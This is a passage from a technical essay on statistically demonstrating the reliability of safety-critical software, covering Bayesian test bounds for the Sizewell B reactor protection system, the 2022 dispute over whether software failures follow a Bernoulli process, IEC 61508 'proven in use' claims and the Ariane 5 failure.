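This is the earlier formula with n + 1 in place of n. For a 99% probability that the pfd is below 0.001, the testers need 4,602 failure-free demands instead of 4,603.

The uniform prior is an odd choice for a reactor protection system because it gives a 50% probability that the system fails on more than half of all demands. An assessor who knows that the developers worked carefully could reasonably start from a more favourable prior. One that Korhonen and colleagues plot is equivalent to having already seen 999 demands without a failure, and it would cut the test from 4,602 demands to 3,603. Since the choice of prior can replace about a fifth of the testing, it matters that they insist on documenting the reasons for it.

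The Bayesian calculation can also predict what the system will do next. If the pfd were known, the probability that the next N demands all succeed would be (1 − p)ᴺ. Averaging this over the updated distribution gives

(n + 1)/(n + N + 1).

After 5,000 demands without a failure, the probability that the next 40 all succeed is 5,001/5,041, or 99.2%. Forty demands might represent 40 years of operation at one demand a year. At ten a year, the same period would bring 400 demands, and the probability falls to 92.6%. For the next 5,001 demands it is exactly one half, so the test record gives only about even odds of an equally long run without failure.

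Korhonen and colleagues warn against making such predictions from the upper bound. Treating 0.001 as the system's actual pfd gives a 3.9% chance of at least one failure in 40 demands, about five times the Bayesian figure of 0.8%.

### What happens after a failure

If the system fails once in n demands, the 95% bound is the value of p at which the probability of no more than one failure is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

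With one failure in n demands, the upper bound is about 4.74/n. One failure in 2,995 demands therefore raises the bound from 0.001 to about 0.0016, and bringing the bound back to 0.001 takes about 4,740 demands in total, with no second failure.

That bound describes the system with its fault still in place. In practice, engineers fix the fault, and they then need to test the new version on a new random sample of demands. They can't count the whole earlier run as failure-free, because those demands provide no evidence about the fix, which is also Littlewood's objection to reliability growth models. Repeating the same demands on the new version isn't enough either. The engineers have just made sure that the failing demand works, and the program's response to the others provides no evidence about demands that nobody has tried.

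EDF did this when it tested a device that should raise an alarm if a strain reading changes by more than 60 units in seven seconds. Kuball reports that in the first series of more than 3,000 tests, the device missed some changes that were only just fast enough to require an alarm. The testers traced this to an undocumented feature that rounded the time setting down to a multiple of five seconds. If the device measured over five seconds instead of seven, it would have registered a steady rise of 61 units in seven seconds as a rise of only 44. EDF changed the configuration and ran a new set of tests, with no failures.

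Starting again from zero has its own weakness, because it ignores the earlier failures. Suppose a team's fixes achieve nothing and the pfd stays at 0.001. Each new run of 2,995 demands then has a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, so a team willing to make up to 20 attempts has a 64% chance of passing.

Littlewood and Wright proposed Bayesian stopping rules that make the test longer after each failure. Their first rule starts from a uniform prior, counts every demand and failure so far, and continues the test until there is a 99% probability that the pfd is below 0.001. Their second rule continues the test until there is a 99% probability that the next 46 demands will all succeed, however many failures have occurred. This is the same probability that 4,602 demands without a failure would give. The table compares the total demands under each rule, using Korhonen and colleagues' figures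 for the two Bayesian rules.

| Failures | Start again from zero | Rule based on the pfd | Rule based on prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,603 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 4,604 to 9,206 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 4,605 to 13,809 | 8,402 | 13,855 |

The totals in the first column depend on when the failures occur, but the totals for the Bayesian rules do not, because both rules treat the pfd as unchanged by the fix.

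Under the pfd rule, a system that fails on demand 4,602 needs only 2,033 more clean demands after the fix. On their own, 2,033 clean demands support a pfd of only about 0.0023 at 99% confidence, so the modified system gets an easier test than a new one would. The rule also adds fewer demands for the second failure than for the first, although a second failure would make most people more suspicious. Littlewood and Wright concluded that the pfd rule was not cautious enough and recommended the prediction rule. Under the prediction rule, even the latest possible failure must be followed by at least 4,626 clean demands, slightly more than a fresh start would require.

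Korhonen and colleagues say the certification of the Sizewell B system used the prediction rule. Bishop and Povyakalo say the nuclear practice is to correct the software and test it again from scratch. The choice makes a difference of one demand for a run without failures.

A more realistic model would give the old results some weight, but less than if nothing had changed. Korhonen and colleagues tried a model in which each fix was as likely to make the system worse as better, sometimes by a lot. In their example, a system failed three times in 4,500 demands and then completed 400 without failing. The model gave a 95% probability that the pfd was below 0.002, whereas the last 400 demands alone give a bound of about 0.0075. They acknowledge that the result may depend heavily on how the analyst models the effect of a fix.

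### Why the assumptions suit a reactor

All these calculations treat the demands as a Bernoulli process, with independent outcomes and a constant pfd. Littlewood and Strigini think this is reasonable for reactor protection. Real demands may be a year apart, so one is unlikely to affect the outcome of the next. Operators normally reset the system after a trip, which returns the software to the same initial state. The plant's physics is also well understood, so engineers can simulate an emergency and know the correct response.

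Test demands arrive minutes after a reset, but a real demand may come after months of continuous running. Bishop and Povyakalo note that accelerated testing is valid only if the time since the last reset makes no difference. A counter that overflows after 200 days, for example, would make the protection system fail in service but would never show up in the tests.

An oracle that checks only for a trip is simple, but it can miss failures because the system may also have to start pumps and open valves in time. If an oracle detects only a fraction c of failures, the 95% bound rises from 3/n to 3/(cn), so missing half of them doubles the bound. A trip-only oracle would also pass a system that trips the reactor continually, which is safe but prevents the plant from generating electricity.

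Testers at Sizewell B also had the hardware for only one component of the system. Bishop and Povyakalo's 2020 paper gives a way to combine separate tests of components without assuming that the components fail independently. Analysts find every group of components whose joint failure would defeat the system, and count the tests on each group. The group with the fewest tests sets the bound. In a chain of two devices where the failure of either defeats the system, 3,000 failure-free tests of each give a bound of 3/3,000 for the chain. The tests must still give each device the inputs it would receive as part of the whole system.

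### Errors in the choice of transients

The most serious uncertainty is the relative frequency of different emergencies. Protection systems face few real demands, so analysts have little experience for estimating how often the rarer ones occur. In some cases they may make little attempt to estimate this. For EDF's tests of motor protection relays, Kuball lists four protective functions in each operating sequence, each with a weight of exactly 0.25. These equal weights look more like a convenient assumption than a measurement.

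Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) calculate how much the bound on a system's failure probability can rise if testers misjudge how often each class of demand occurs. In their example, a system handles 3,000 test demands in five classes without failure, which gives a 95% confidence bound of 0.001 per demand. One class makes up an estimated 0.2% of demands, so it gets six tests. If its true share is 10.2%, the bound rises to 0.040, because six tests without failure are compatible with a failure probability of up to 39% in that class, and 39% of 10.2% is about 0.040.

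The remedy is to run more tests where the estimate is doubtful. Running 300 more tests of the rare class lowers the bound to about 0.0022. Running 300 more in every class increases the total number of tests by half, and keeps the bound at 0.001 even if the estimated share of any one class is wrong by ten percentage points.

Extra tests on the emergencies the analysts listed can't show how the system would handle one they left out, or how often such an emergency occurs. The system may fail on every demand of that kind, so the analysts have to add the omitted emergencies' full share of real demands to the bound. To support a pfd of 0.001, they must be sure that this share is less than one demand in a thousand.

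## The 2022 dispute over whether software failures can be modelled statistically

The Sizewell B calculations assume that every demand has the same probability of failure, whatever happened on earlier demands. In January 2022, Daniels and Tudor, two engineers at British software companies, attacked that assumption in the first issue of the *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal*. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022), they called the use of a Bernoulli process to model software failures "fundamentally flawed". They accept that a run of a program either succeeds or fails, but argue that the probability of success is seldom the same from one run to the next, so a long record without failures gives engineers exaggerated confidence.

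One of their targets was a guide to the method by Ladkin and Littlewood. Littlewood replied with Strigini in a letter to the journal that May, and Ladkin replied in an article that July. The guide had already caused an argument while in draft. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) wanted to replace Annex D of Part 7 of IEC 61508, which tabulates how many demands or hours without failure a program needs for each safety integrity level (SIL). They thought the annex had too little information about when the table applies.

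### A counter that overflows

Daniels and Tudor's first example is a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter every time it runs, and the counter cannot go above 65,535. After 65,535 successful runs, an observer would feel most confident in the program, but the next run is certain to fail because the counter wraps round to zero and the program produces a wrong output.

By the 3/n rule, 65,535 clean demands support an upper bound of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ on the probability of failure on demand, at 95% confidence. If the program carries on after wrapping, it fails once in every 65,536 runs, a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The bound is therefore correct as a long-run average, but it is useless to anyone who depends on the next run, which will fail.

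Ladkin agrees that these runs are not a Bernoulli process, as he showed with his own one-byte counter. He objects that Daniels and Tudor never say what counts as a trial or what state it starts from. If the program clears its memory before each calculation, as programmers normally arrange, the counter starts from zero every time and never overflows.

This answers the objection only if the system also resets in service. For programs that keep their memory between runs, one of two approaches in Strigini and Littlewood's 1997 guidelines is to treat everything from one reset to the next as a single demand, or trial. If the program runs 1,000 times a day and operators restart it every night, each day is a trial and the counter never passes 1,000. If they restart it once a year, each trial lasts a year and includes five overflows. The 65,535 clean runs then count as about the first 66 days of one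 trial.

Alternatively, testers can set the stored values before each run to imitate earlier use, and count those values as part of the demand. If they pick the counter's starting value at random, each trial has a 1 in 65,536 chance of failing, whatever happened in the others. They then have a 63% chance of exposing the fault in 65,535 trials, and a 95% chance in about 196,000.

So the counter shows that it is a mistake to count runs without considering what the program stores between them. Defining a trial properly solves this problem, but can be hard. A telephone exchange stores calls in progress, billing records and the state of every line, and Strigini and Littlewood say that the best way to reach a realistic state may be to run it under load for a while. Testers can then treat calls far apart in time as independent, if they have good reason to think that the effects of one call soon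 fade. Even restarting a computer may not clear everything. Ladkin and Littlewood report a colleague's observation that Linux deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up, as a source of random numbers.

### A fault on 29 February

In the second example, a program mishandles 29 February and has no other fault. Someone starts it on 1 March 2016. It runs for 35,040 hours without failing, then fails on 29 February 2020. Daniels and Tudor say that an observer would have had a high degree of confidence that the program was correct.

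Under the Poisson model, 35,040 hours without a failure are only enough to claim, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most about 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, or one failure in about 11,700 hours. That is too high even for SIL 1, the least strict level, which requires a rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour and would take about 300,000 failure-free hours to demonstrate. The bound is also misleading, because it implies at most a 0.2% chance of failure in the next 24 hours, when the program is certain to fail in that time.

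Littlewood and Strigini reply that if the date affects the program's behaviour, the assessor must sample all the dates on which people will use it. They call leaving this out "a textbook mistake" and say it is no reason to give up statistical evidence. Ladkin goes further and argues that a service record contains only past dates, so it supports no conclusion about how the program will handle future ones.

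Taken literally, that would rule out service records for any program whose behaviour depends on the date. Testers can avoid the problem by setting the clock forward. If they draw dates at random from a four-year cycle, they need about 4,400 of them for a 95% chance of including 29 February. A tester who knew that the program used the date would instead test 29 February directly, which takes one run. Ladkin suggests separating the part of the program that depends on the date and analysing its code without running it, then using statistics for the rest. He admits that the separation may not succeed.

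### Debug modes and Easter eggs

Some programs have modes that ordinary users never see, such as a debugging mode. Others contain Easter eggs, surprises that programmers hide for users to find. Excel 97 had a flight simulator that opened after a long sequence of keys and clicks, and Google Earth had one that opened with Ctrl+Alt+A. Daniels and Tudor point out that a program that accidentally enters such a mode, possibly after years of normal operation, stops performing its intended function.

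Ladkin replies that the trigger for a hidden mode is an input like any other. If it occurs by chance in ordinary use, the failures it causes are part of the failure rate. The Excel sequence would add almost nothing to that rate because hardly anyone would type it by accident, whereas a user could easily press Ctrl+Alt+A by mistake. He concedes that modelling becomes difficult if triggers do not occur by chance. This difficulty arises with another of Daniels and Tudor's cases, malicious code set to run under conditions the attacker chooses.

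Hidden modes are also a problem when a program moves to a new use. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a customer whose equipment occasionally sends the exact combination that switches on the debug mode, although that combination never occurs in the program's earlier record. They conclude that the distribution of inputs in future use must be "identical" to the distribution in the record, not "merely similar".

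That is stricter than their example requires. If the combination makes up one demand in 500, it adds at most 0.002 to the pfd, provided the program leaves debug mode before the next demand. An assessor who can put a limit on the difference between the old and new use can add that limit to the bound. If the program stays in debug mode, every later demand also fails, which is again a problem of stored state.

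### Clustered defects and clustered failures

Daniels and Tudor cite a study of a library of numerical routines in which about 80% of the components had no known defect. They say that if a program has ten components and ten defects, two of the components probably contain all ten defects. Anyone who finds one defect should therefore expect more in the same component, and Daniels and Tudor know of no failure model that allows for this.

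Ladkin says he does not see what this has to do with a Bernoulli process. He is right about an unaltered program, because the pfd does not depend on where in the code the faults are. Daniels and Tudor say later in the article that defect density is a property of the code, while failure rates result from the code's interaction with its environment. Their point matters more after a failed test. If engineers repair one fault in a component that probably contains others, they have a reason to distrust the repaired program, and a simple count of demands without failure does not reflect that reason.

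Failures that cluster in time do threaten the method. Strigini and Littlewood list several causes. A failure may leave corrupt data behind, or it may be a sign of an overload that will last for a while. In a control program, the inputs change gradually, so once they enter a range that causes failure, they tend to stay there. In each case another failure is more likely after the first, and testers who assume independence will underestimate the probability of failure on demand.

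Littlewood and Strigini's letter points to an extensive literature on models without a constant pfd. One example from the same year comes from Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. Their model has two quantities, the pfd p and the probability r that a failure is followed at once by another failure. The probability of n clean demands in a row is

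(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − r)p/(1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹.

If r equals p, a failure on one demand doesn't change the chance of failure on the next, and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. If nine failures in ten are followed by another, r is 0.9, and supporting a pfd of 0.001 at 95% confidence takes about 29,900 clean demands instead of 2,995. If r is 1, the probability of a clean run is 1 − p however long the run is, so thousands of clean demands are no better evidence than one.

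A record with no failures cannot show whether failures cluster. In a mailing-list post with the same title as Ladkin and Littlewood's draft, Jones (2015) suggested that engineers find out which distribution their data follow and then choose the matching analysis. That is sensible for a program that fails fairly often, but little help with one that has never failed. Salako and Zhao instead ask the assessor to state her confidence that the trials are independent, and then work out the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with her answer. They find that assuming independence outright can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

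Their model accounts for only the previous demand, so it could not predict a failure after exactly 65,535 successes. Predicting that failure requires knowing about the counter.

### A million copies for an hour each

In their last example, Daniels and Tudor compare one copy of a program running for a million hours with a million copies running for an hour each. The total running time is the same, but they argue that the million short runs provide no confidence that the program will run for even two hours.

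Ladkin restates this in terms of trials. He says that a million trials on one copy are the same, or very nearly the same, as one trial on each of a million copies, and that anyone who wants to count hours should use a continuous-time model. He is right about trials, provided that each starts from the same state and the demands come from the same operational profile. But this does not answer the objection about hours. Suppose a program gradually fills its memory and fails 100 hours after each restart. A million one-hour runs, each after a restart, would never reveal the fault, but a single copy left running would fail on the fifth day. Switching to a Poisson process would not help, because it assumes a constant failure rate, which excludes this kind of build-up.

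A single long run has the opposite weakness, because all of its million hours (about 114 years) may be spent at one site with one set of habits. Strigini and Littlewood warn that a few long test runs may happen to represent the same kind of mission and so bias the estimate. They want enough different missions to cover the range of failure rates, and runs long enough to show any change over time. A total number of hours is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many copies ran and how long each ran between restarts.

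### Knowing what affects the outcome

An assessor who knows that a counter or a date affects the program can include it in the demand and sample it, but it is much harder to know that nothing else affects the program. Ladkin retells a story about a ship whose radar stopped working in an area of the North Sea where experimenters were jamming satellite navigation (GPS) signals. The radar's manufacturer said that it did not use GPS, but the experimenters asked the suppliers of its parts and found one small component that relied on GPS for timing.

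Tests with a working GPS signal would not have revealed this, however many the software passed. As with an emergency left out of a reactor's tests, an assessor would have to add to the bound the full proportion of real demands in which the untested condition occurs, and she cannot do that for a condition she does not suspect.

Somebody has to read the code, question the suppliers or test the system with a jammer to find a dependency like this. Ladkin says that developers of safety-critical systems must understand exactly what their systems take as input, and that building on library functions nobody has analysed is generally unacceptable. These conditions are demanding for a large modern program, and Daniels and Tudor have good reason to doubt that engineers usually meet them.

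An assessor who has a long service record for a program needs somewhat less knowledge. If ships lose the GPS signal from time to time, their records will include the resulting radar failures at roughly the right frequency, even if nobody understands the cause. She doesn't have to list every input, but she needs a reason to believe that the unlisted ones will vary in future as they did in the past. That reason has to come from knowledge of the program and its surroundings, not from the record. Without it, an assessment can be badly wrong, as the leap-year program shows.

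Daniels and Tudor prefer formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a program meets its specification. A proof could expose the counter's overflow no matter how many times the program had run without failing. They describe a 2018 trial on automotive software containing 48 planted errors. Human reviewers, an existing tool and a formal-methods tool from Tudor's company all found the 48. The company's tool also found an error that nobody had planted, and Daniels and Tudor report that it worked 60% to 80% faster. The trial provides evidence about the speed of checking, but not about how often the checked software would fail in use. Proofs also depend on assumptions about the environment, as Daniels and Tudor acknowledge, so an unsuspected GPS component could invalidate a proof as easily as a statistical test.

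### Where the two sides agree

Daniels and Tudor accept that a constant probability may be justified for a software interlock (a device that prevents a dangerous action unless certain conditions hold) written in pure logic with no stored state. Their critics defend the method with similar systems, such as Ladkin's reactor shutdown device, which clears its memory after each shutdown command. The two sides disagree mostly about how many other systems are similar enough, and nobody in the exchange offers a count. Daniels and Tudor think the assumption is unwarranted in most cases, Ladkin thinks engineers can very often define suitable trials, and Littlewood and Strigini say the assumptions are appropriate in many practical situations.

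The two sides also agree about the misuse of Annex D. Ladkin says Daniels and Tudor are "very much correct" that an engineer cannot simply look up a number in its table. Littlewood and Strigini complain that Daniels and Tudor cite no real cases of misuse, but Ladkin and Littlewood had written that, according to assessors, a sizeable number of developers wanted to "put in the numbers" and claim a SIL.

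Both sides accept that testing cannot demonstrate extremely low failure rates, such as the one failure in a billion hours associated with aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this does not justify rejecting statistics for ordinary targets, such as the 10⁻³ required at Sizewell B. They also point out that Daniels and Tudor make a statistical argument themselves when they cite the good service record of aircraft software to support its development standard.

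Ladkin adds that refusing to use statistics has a drawback. A colleague's company makes industrial sensors whose software has not caused a failure in decades. The software predates the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, and under a strict reading of the standard the company would have to write new software before the sensors could be used in a new safety-critical application. The new software might contain faults that the old software lacks. The old software's record is a good reason to keep it, if the new application will use the sensors in much the same way as earlier ones did.

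### A reliability for the pair

When the draft guide caused an argument on a safety engineers' mailing list in 2015, Tudor took a narrower position. He accepted that a program's environment is almost certainly random, but said that the program itself is not and therefore has no reliability. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Littlewood (2015) suggested saying "the reliability of a (software, environment) pair" instead. Littlewood thought the phrase clumsy for everyday use but said it captured what he meant.

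Tudor (2015) replied under the same title the next day, saying only that he had reached the same conclusion as another member of the list. He did not say whether he accepted the wording. But his 2022 article with Daniels attributes failure rates to software's interaction with its environment, which is very nearly what Littlewood had proposed.

The wording meets most of what Tudor asked for because it assigns no failure rate to the code alone. Littlewood can accept it without conceding anything, since his calculations always included an operational profile. In the ticket-machine example, the program forms a different pair with each station. At a third station it would have a different pfd, which nobody could calculate without knowing what the passengers there buy.

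## Reused software, from an operating system with a long record to Ariane 5

Companies often want to reuse software in a new product and cite its past service as evidence that it is reliable enough. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a common case in which a client plans to run critical software on a real-time operating system, one designed to respond within fixed time limits. The software carries out a continuous safety function at safety integrity level (SIL) 3, so its rate of dangerous failure must be below 10⁻⁷ an hour. The client has detailed logs of about 100 million hours of use in which that function never failed.

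By the rule used for Sizewell B, that many failure-free hours support a failure rate of at most 3 × 10⁻⁸ an hour at 95% confidence, which is well below the limit. Ladkin and Littlewood still think an assessor should reject the claim.

### How IEC 61508 treats software

In IEC 61508, a SIL belongs to a safety function, such as opening a relief valve when a vessel overheats. Software is only part of that function, because opening the valve also requires hardware. The software inherits the function's SIL, and so does any other software that the developers cannot show to be separate from it. An operating system can therefore be assigned SIL 3 because a single SIL 3 function depends on it.

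The standard sets a numerical target for the function but none for the software. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, explains that the numbers concern random failures, and the standard classes software failures as systematic. Software instead gets a "systematic capability" (SC), which Ladkin describes as a non-numerical quality in a mailing-list post, *What do we know about software reliability?* (2020). A component with SC 3 can implement a SIL 3 function, but one with SC 2 cannot. Developers can claim a higher SC if they have used more of the techniques the standard lists. Ladkin thinks the general idea is "sort of right" but finds the lists too much like boxes to tick. For example, an assessor asks whether the developers used formal methods, but not how or for what.

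The grades also have no established connection with failure rates. Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, describes a team that followed a SIL 1 process to write 200,000 lines of code. The team found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and he estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained. After 1,060 hours of final testing, the worst-case formula N/(eT) put the upper limit at one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. SIL 1 requires an average of at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. The true rate may have been much lower than the limit. The system later ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, but that is far too short to show that it met SIL 1.

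Bishop's other objection is that the number of faults grows with the size of the program. Methods that leave three faults in every thousand lines will leave 3,000 in a program of a million lines, so the same list of techniques cannot guarantee the same failure rate for a small program and a large one.

Ladkin and Littlewood argue that software has a numerical target whether or not the standard states one. If the function fails whenever the software does, the software's failure rate must be no higher than the rate allowed for the function. They know of very few cases in which anyone has shown an assessor that the software meets this requirement.

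### "Proven in use" and the table in Annex D

IEC 61508 allows a company to reuse software that wasn't developed to the standard if the software is "proven in use", meaning that its record in service is good enough. Annex D of Part 7 gives guidance on how long the record should be. It describes the approach as "particularly appropriate as part of the qualification of operating systems", which is what the client has in mind.

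Ladkin and Littlewood's draft replacement for the annex has a similar table of the failure-free experience needed for each SIL, but the figures differ by a factor of ten. For continuous functions at 95% confidence they are:

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours needed, Ladkin and Littlewood | Hours needed, Annex D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 30 million |
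| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 300 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 3 billion |

Both sets of figures come from the same formula. Ladkin and Littlewood use the lenient end of each band, so their figure for SIL 3 is 3/10⁻⁷, or 30 million hours. Annex D uses the strict end, which gives 3/10⁻⁸, or 300 million hours. For functions that act on demand, the SIL 3 figures are 3,000 demands at the lenient end and 30,000 at the strict end.

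The standard requires only the lenient end, since any rate below 10⁻⁷ an hour meets SIL 3. Someone who collects 300 million hours for a SIL 3 claim has shown a rate of 10⁻⁸, the limit for SIL 4. The choice matters to the client, whose 100 million hours are more than three times what Ladkin and Littlewood's table requires but only a third of what Annex D requires.

In October 2026 the second edition of the standard, from 2010, was still current. So was IEC/TS 61508-3-1, a 2016 technical specification that adds requirements for proven-in-use software. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2026) registered the final draft of a new Part 3 on 1 June, and voting closes on 13 November. According to the IEC's list of changes, the new Part 3 includes the requirements of the 2016 specification and extends them to SC 3, which the client would need, and SC 4. The IEC has also revised Annex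 D, with new wording, explanations and examples, and its new text of Part 1 clarifies how the standard's scope applies to artificial intelligence.

### What is wrong with the client's claim

The client has treated failures of the operating system as a Poisson process, in which the chance of failure in the next hour never changes. Ladkin's 2015 paper argues that the chance does change. The probability of failing within the next few microseconds is 1 when an inevitable failure is that close, but almost 0 just after start-up, because nobody would use an operating system that failed so soon.

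The first half of this argument would count against any Poisson process, because every such process has moments just before an event, and anyone who picks one with hindsight will find that the event was certain. Ladkin admits that somebody could probably find a way around his example. The second half is more serious, because memory that fills up or a counter that grows can make failure more likely the longer the system runs.

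Ladkin and Littlewood suggest treating everything from start-up to shut-down as one trial. If the average run lasted 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, the client has 100,000 runs without a failure. The bound is then 3 × 10⁻⁵ per run, which is still 3 × 10⁻⁸ an hour if the new product's runs are like the old ones. But if the new product will stay on for a year at a time, a record made up mostly of six-week runs contains little evidence about the later months.

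The input to each trial is now enormous, because it includes everything the operating system received during the run, in order and with its timing. The client can compare the old use with the new only if the logs contain all of this input. Clock times in the logs must also be converted to relative times, because a particular second in 2014 will never occur again.

Ladkin and Littlewood then point out that no such sequence is likely to have occurred twice. They conclude that future use would have to repeat exactly the sequences in the record, and they cannot see how anyone could show that it will. But statistical evidence does not require exact repetition. Few of the simulated emergencies at Sizewell B would recur exactly, but the tests were still good evidence because analysts had modelled how such emergencies arise and had sampled from the model. The client has no comparable model of the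 inputs an operating system receives. She can check that the new product will run a similar number of tasks and handle interruptions at a similar rate, but she does not know whether those are the features that matter.

Runs may also affect one another through memory that survives a restart, such as the memory Linux uses to seed its random-number generator. Ladkin and Littlewood repeat a story that the generator stopped working properly after a programmer added code to clear this memory. A random seed is probably one of the less harmful things to carry over between runs, and Ladkin thinks there are plausible ways to deal with it. The assessor still has to find out what else survives a restart.

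The logs may also have missed failures, because one failure can hide another or stop the logging software. If the client's monitoring caught only 30% of failures, the bound would rise from 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is the upper limit for SIL 3.

The operating record may not cover some conditions at all, such as a debug or maintenance mode. If once every 1,000 hours the client's equipment happened to send the combination of inputs that switches it on, the function would fail at least 10,000 times as often as SIL 3 allows. The record may also not cover the loss of a GPS signal. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a case, much like that of the ship's radar, in which the developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS, but the software stopped working soon after the assessors switched on a jammer.

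These objections are weaker for small pieces of software. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of a function that acts when a temperature rises too fast. The function has to store recent readings, but an assessor can treat a short series of readings as a single demand if nothing older affects the result. An assessor can't do this for an operating system, because older inputs can still affect what it does.

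### A sensor in a hotter plant

The 2010 edition of Part 3 requires only that the new use of proven software be "sufficiently similar" to the old. In *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”*, Ladkin (2013) uses an invented example of a temperature sensor to show how badly relying on that requirement can go wrong.

The sensor's software has run for more than half a million hours on 100 devices without a dangerous failure. The air around these devices is normally about 100°C. Occasionally it reaches 500°C and contains caustic chemicals, and the operators then shut the plant down and inspect the equipment. A new customer's plant reaches those conditions for a few hours every day. The sensor's specification allows for this, so an assessor accepts the two uses as similar enough.

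The supplier has meanwhile had to change some secondary chips, and the new ones report errors more often in extreme conditions, sometimes four at once. The software has room to log four simultaneous errors twice, but the third time it overflows its storage and stops. In the old plants, the operators always shut everything down after extreme conditions, which cleared the storage. In the new plant, the sensor fails about once a fortnight, roughly 300 times as often as SIL 1 allows.

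Half a million hours of operation would have been enough for SIL 1 if the conditions had been the same. (Ladkin gives the required 300,000 hours a confidence of 90%, but the usual formula gives 95%.) The supplier fixes the fault, analyses the software thoroughly and builds up another half-million hours in plants like the new one. Then a customer asks for SIL 2, which requires 3 million hours. The supplier says this will take two or three more years, so the customer buys from a competitor that keeps poorer records but has used the recommended development methods. The competitor's claim is valid under IEC 61508. Ladkin leaves open whether the supplier did anything wrong, but the story suggests that companies have little commercial reason to collect statistical evidence when using the recommended methods is enough.

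### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4.

The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. Before launch, the system has to align itself by finding which way is down and which way is north. On earlier Ariane rockets, the alignment program kept running for 50 seconds after the system entered flight mode, which happened nine seconds before launch on Ariane 4. If the countdown stopped in those last seconds, the launch team could restart it without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature,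 but the engineers kept it. The Board presumed that they did not want to change software that worked well.

After lift-off the alignment results were meaningless, but the program kept calculating them. One result, the horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program converted the horizontal bias from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause an error in such a conversion. They protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that their values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

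On Ariane 4, the horizontal bias stayed small enough to convert. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity much faster early in its flight, and after about 37 seconds the value became too large. The unit detected the error and shut down its processor, as its specification required for any error of this type.

Ariane 5 carried two of these units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The standby unit had shut down for the same reason up to 72 milliseconds earlier. The active unit sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which used it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the air tore the boosters loose, and the self-destruct system destroyed the rocket, as designed.

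The designers had planned for random hardware failures. If each unit had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down in flight, both would break down on only one flight in a million. The second unit gives no such protection against a design fault, because it runs the same program on the same flight and fails at almost the same moment. According to the Board, the designers assumed software was correct until it was shown to be faulty. The Board recommended assuming it was faulty until it was shown to be correct.

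Testing could have exposed the fault. The supplier could have fed the unit simulated signals for an Ariane 5 flight, but the unit's specification did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory. Simulations of the whole flight control system used software models instead of the real units. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted the technical reasons for this as sound, but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the units.

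Safety engineers still disagree about whether the accident discredits statistical arguments from past use. In a 2013 mailing-list exchange, Nancy Leveson argued that it disproved the assumption that successful running time can justify trust in software. *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (Bishop, 2013) quotes Ladkin's reply that the statistical method requires the old and new inputs to have the same distribution, and that Ariane 5's inputs did not overlap with the old ones at all. The claim of no overlap is right if a demand is a whole flight, because every Ariane 5 flight on the planned trajectory would have reached the value that stopped the units. Many individual readings must have overlapped, however, since the units worked normally on the ground and for the first half-minute of flight.

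### How far a changed profile can raise the failure probability

"Sufficiently similar" can have an exact meaning. Let p(x) be the probability of demand x in the old use and p′(x) its probability in the new one. Suppose that no demand becomes more than k times as likely, so that p′(x) ≤ k p(x) for every x. If F is the failure region, then

new pfd = Σ p′(x) ≤ k Σ p(x) = k × old pfd,

with both sums taken over the demands in F. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) can therefore rise at most k-fold. It rises by the full factor only if the whole failure region lies among the demands whose probability rises most. That happens when the ticket program moves from the commuter station to the museum. Group tickets become 50 times as common, no other ticket rises by more, and the pfd goes from 0.001 to 0.050.

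The confidence bound rises by the same factor. If n demands without failure give a bound of 3/n in the old use, they give 3k/n in the new one. Bishop and Povyakalo derive such a rule for classes of demand, which holds if the mix within each class stays the same. They note that this is equivalent to reducing the number of relevant tests from n to n/k.

This is less strict than Ladkin and Littlewood's requirement that the two distributions be identical. The client's bound of 3 × 10⁻⁸ an hour can increase by a factor of about 3.3 before it reaches the SIL 3 limit. If she could show that no kind of demand will arrive more than three times as often per hour as before, and could answer the other objections, her claim would still hold after the move.

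The rule soon stops being useful for larger changes. Suppose a program fails only on one rare kind of demand, which makes up one in a million demands in its present use. With a pfd of 10⁻⁶, it had about a 90% chance of handling 100,000 demands without failing, and it did. A new customer then sends the rare demand once in every hundred. The pfd is now 0.01, and the program has only a 37% chance of handling the customer's first 100 demands without failing.

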